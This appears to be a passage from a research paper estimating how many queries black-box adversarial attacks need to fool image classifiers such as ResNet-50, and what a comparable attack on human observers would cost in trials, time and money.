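After 20,000 queries against ResNet-50, the median perturbation found by HopSkipJump had an ℓ2 size of 0.84, so at least half of the pictures have a successful perturbation no larger than that. The table shows the resulting estimates for a picture with D = 0.84. The ratios are lower bounds, since a longer search might have found a smaller perturbation.

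| Permitted ℓ2 size | Ratio r | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4 | 23 | 440 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 6 | 6,900 |

DPAttack did better than this, as expected, because its starting pattern is already useful. It fooled ResNet-50 on half of the pictures within 50 queries at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, but needed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to do the same at an ℓ2 limit of 5. The order is still right, as is the steep rise in the number of queries when the limit shrinks.

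Adversarial training is meant to remove every working perturbation up to the size used in training. Where it succeeds on WideResNet-50, the smallest working perturbation exceeds 0.031, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 is at most 1.6 times as large. An attack without prior knowledge would then need about 150,000 correct answers. This estimate applies the ℓ2 formula to an ℓ∞ limit, which is reasonable if the attacker keeps only the signs of the estimated direction and the gradient's values follow a bell-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues found such a curve when they averaged gradients over 1,000 photographs.

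With an ℓ∞ limit, the ratio also determines how many signs the attacker has to get right. If a pattern has the correct sign for a share q of the picture's numbers, and its mistakes are spread evenly over important and unimportant numbers, the effects of the right and wrong signs partly cancel. The pattern then has to be 1/(2q − 1) times as strong as the best one. The attacker therefore needs 52.5% of the signs right at a ratio of 20, barely more than guessing would give, and 81% at a ratio of 1.6.

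Yet DPAttack fooled the defended network on almost half of the pictures, and half of those successes took 90 queries or fewer. After 90 random probes, the perturbation would still be about 51 times longer than necessary, so an unguided search cannot explain these successes. In some cases the training had failed, since DPAttack succeeded on 27% of pictures even at a limit of 0.03. In the other cases, the coarse patterns it tries must resemble perturbations that fool the network. A good family of patterns matters even more when the ratio is small.

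Assuming a flat boundary also overestimates how much random noise it takes to change an ordinary network's answer. With a flat boundary 0.84 units away, a typical random pattern would reach it only after about 408 units, but Liu and colleagues measured an average of 49 for random noise on ResNet-50. They used different pictures and perhaps a different version of the network, but those differences could hardly account for an eightfold gap. Real boundaries evidently bend, or there are many of them, so the formula is better at ranking cases by difficulty than at predicting an exact number of queries.

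### What to expect from a person

Under the same assumptions, the same formula estimates how many trials an attack on a person would need. If each answer is correct with a fixed probability, the number of trials is multiplied by the factor given earlier, which is 4 for answers that are 75% correct, 25 for 60% and 2,500 for 51%. The table gives the number of trials for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

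| Ratio r | All answers correct | 75% correct | 60% correct | 51% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,000 | 320,000 | 2.0 million | 200 million |
| 5 | 9,900 | 39,000 | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 10 | 2,400 | 9,600 | 60,000 | 6.0 million |
| 20 | 590 | 2,400 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 50 | 95 | 380 | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| 100 | 24 | 95 | 590 | 59,000 |

An attack should succeed within the human-scale budget where the entry is below 10,000. This requires a ratio of about 5 if all answers are correct, about 10 if 75% are correct, and about 25 if 60% are correct. If only 51% are correct, even a ratio of 100 is not enough.

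The experimenter can't choose the ratio and the reliability independently, because both depend on how abruptly the observer's answers change near the boundary. Suppose the odds of answering "cat" triple every k units from the unaltered dog picture to the boundary and beyond. If the observer calls the unaltered picture a dog 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of "dog", so the boundary is at least 2.7k units away. With an ℓ2 limit of 30, the ratio can then be at most 11/k.

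The observer in the earlier examples, who had k = 10, could name the unaltered picture that reliably only if the boundary were at least 27 units away, which limits the ratio to at most 1.1. A high ratio requires an observer whose answers change over a short distance, and such an observer also answers random probes of size 30 more reliably.

With 10,000 trials, an unguided attack fails at any ratio below about 5, however sharply the observer's answers change. Above about 32, it should succeed with anyone who names the unaltered picture correctly 95% of the time. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on k. The thresholds are about 15 and 58 with 1,000 trials, and about 49 and 110 with 100 trials. At a ratio of 32, the boundary would be less than one unit from the unaltered picture. For comparison, changing every number in the picture by one step out of 255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5.

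Nobody knows the ratio for people, and existing experiments leave a wide plausible range, from just over 1 to roughly 200. The ratio must be above 1 for most pictures, because Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations of size 30 usually changed the category people reported. Very high ratios seem unlikely, because random perturbations of that size would then change people's reports fairly often. At a ratio of 200, a flat boundary would be 0.15 units away, and about one random perturbation in 40 would carry the picture across it.

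People's stability under random perturbations is not good evidence that they are harder to fool than a network. Liu and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 47 to ResNet-50's decision boundary along a random noise pattern. A single random pattern of size 30 would therefore leave most of that network's labels unchanged too, yet an attack can fool it on nearly every picture with a smaller perturbation.

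However, a low ratio is more likely. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as to disrupt a similar adversarially trained network. If the smallest working perturbations differ by a similar factor, people's ratio is about half that network's at the same limit. People's ratio would then probably be below 10, and an unguided attack would fail on most pictures even with 10,000 trials. The largest uncertainty is whether some family of coarse patterns suits human vision as well as DPAttack's patterns suit networks. If so, the attack could succeed much sooner than the table suggests.

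A failed attack would reveal little about a person's robustness. An unguided attack with 1,000 trials needs the permitted perturbation to be 15 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. For two observers with perfectly reliable answers and boundaries 3 and 25 units away, it is only 10 and 1.2 times that distance, so the attack should fail on both. Even with 10,000 perfectly reliable answers, a failure would indicate only that the nearest boundary is probably more than 6 units away. A perturbation about a fifth of the permitted size could still change the person's answer.

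### The cost of a human benchmark

Testing a person the way Liu and colleagues test a network would take up to 200,000 trials, with as many as 1,000 for each of 200 pictures. At 750 trials an hour, the full 200,000 would take about 267 hours. One person would need about seven and a half years at the yearly rate of Allen and colleagues' participants. If 20 people shared the work, each would answer for over 13 hours and cover only 10 pictures.

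At the online rates of $5 to $7.50 per 1,000 answers, the trials would cost $1,000 to $1,500, excluding fees. But in an attack on one observer, the same person must give all 1,000 answers about a picture, and the workers in those studies gave only 200 to 380 each.

The network test used far fewer queries than its budget. DPAttack stops at the first success, and its successful attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 131 queries. The whole test, including the five pictures on which the attack failed, took about 30,500 queries, or less than nine minutes at 60 queries a second. An experimenter testing a person could also stop at the first success, but if most attacks fail, most pictures will require all 1,000 trials.

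The network's stopping rule would also be useless with people. An observer with a 5% lapse rate gives about 2.5% wrong answers between two labels even without a perturbation. In 100 such trials, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 92%.

If the first wrong label counts as a success, this observer would appear easier to fool than ResNet-50, on which DPAttack needed a real perturbation to reach a 66% success rate.

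The experimenter therefore has to retest any picture that draws a wrong answer. A quick way is to show it again later, mixed in with other pictures, and drop it at the first correct answer. Lapses would trigger about 25 retests in 1,000 trials, and nearly all would end after one extra trial. But if a perturbation fools the observer 60% of the time, this rule would still drop it on 40% of first retests. Allowing a few correct answers before dropping a picture would take more trials but lose fewer real successes.

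Whatever survives needs a final test against the more-than-half criterion. To measure one picture's response rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

0.25 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 96 trials

when the rate is near 50%. The experimenter must also check that the observer names the unaltered picture reliably. Twenty correct answers out of 20 would put that rate above 86% with 95% confidence. For 200 pictures, these two checks add up to 23,200 trials, or 31 hours, if every picture reaches the final test.

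A smaller test of ten pictures at 1,000 trials each would fit into one person's budget, taking 10,000 trials before any checks. If the attack failed on all ten, the 95% upper limit on this observer's success rate for similar pictures would be 26%. Twenty pictures would lower that limit to 14% but take about 27 hours. Both limits apply only to the attack and budget tested, so they don't rule out perturbations that a better-informed search might find.
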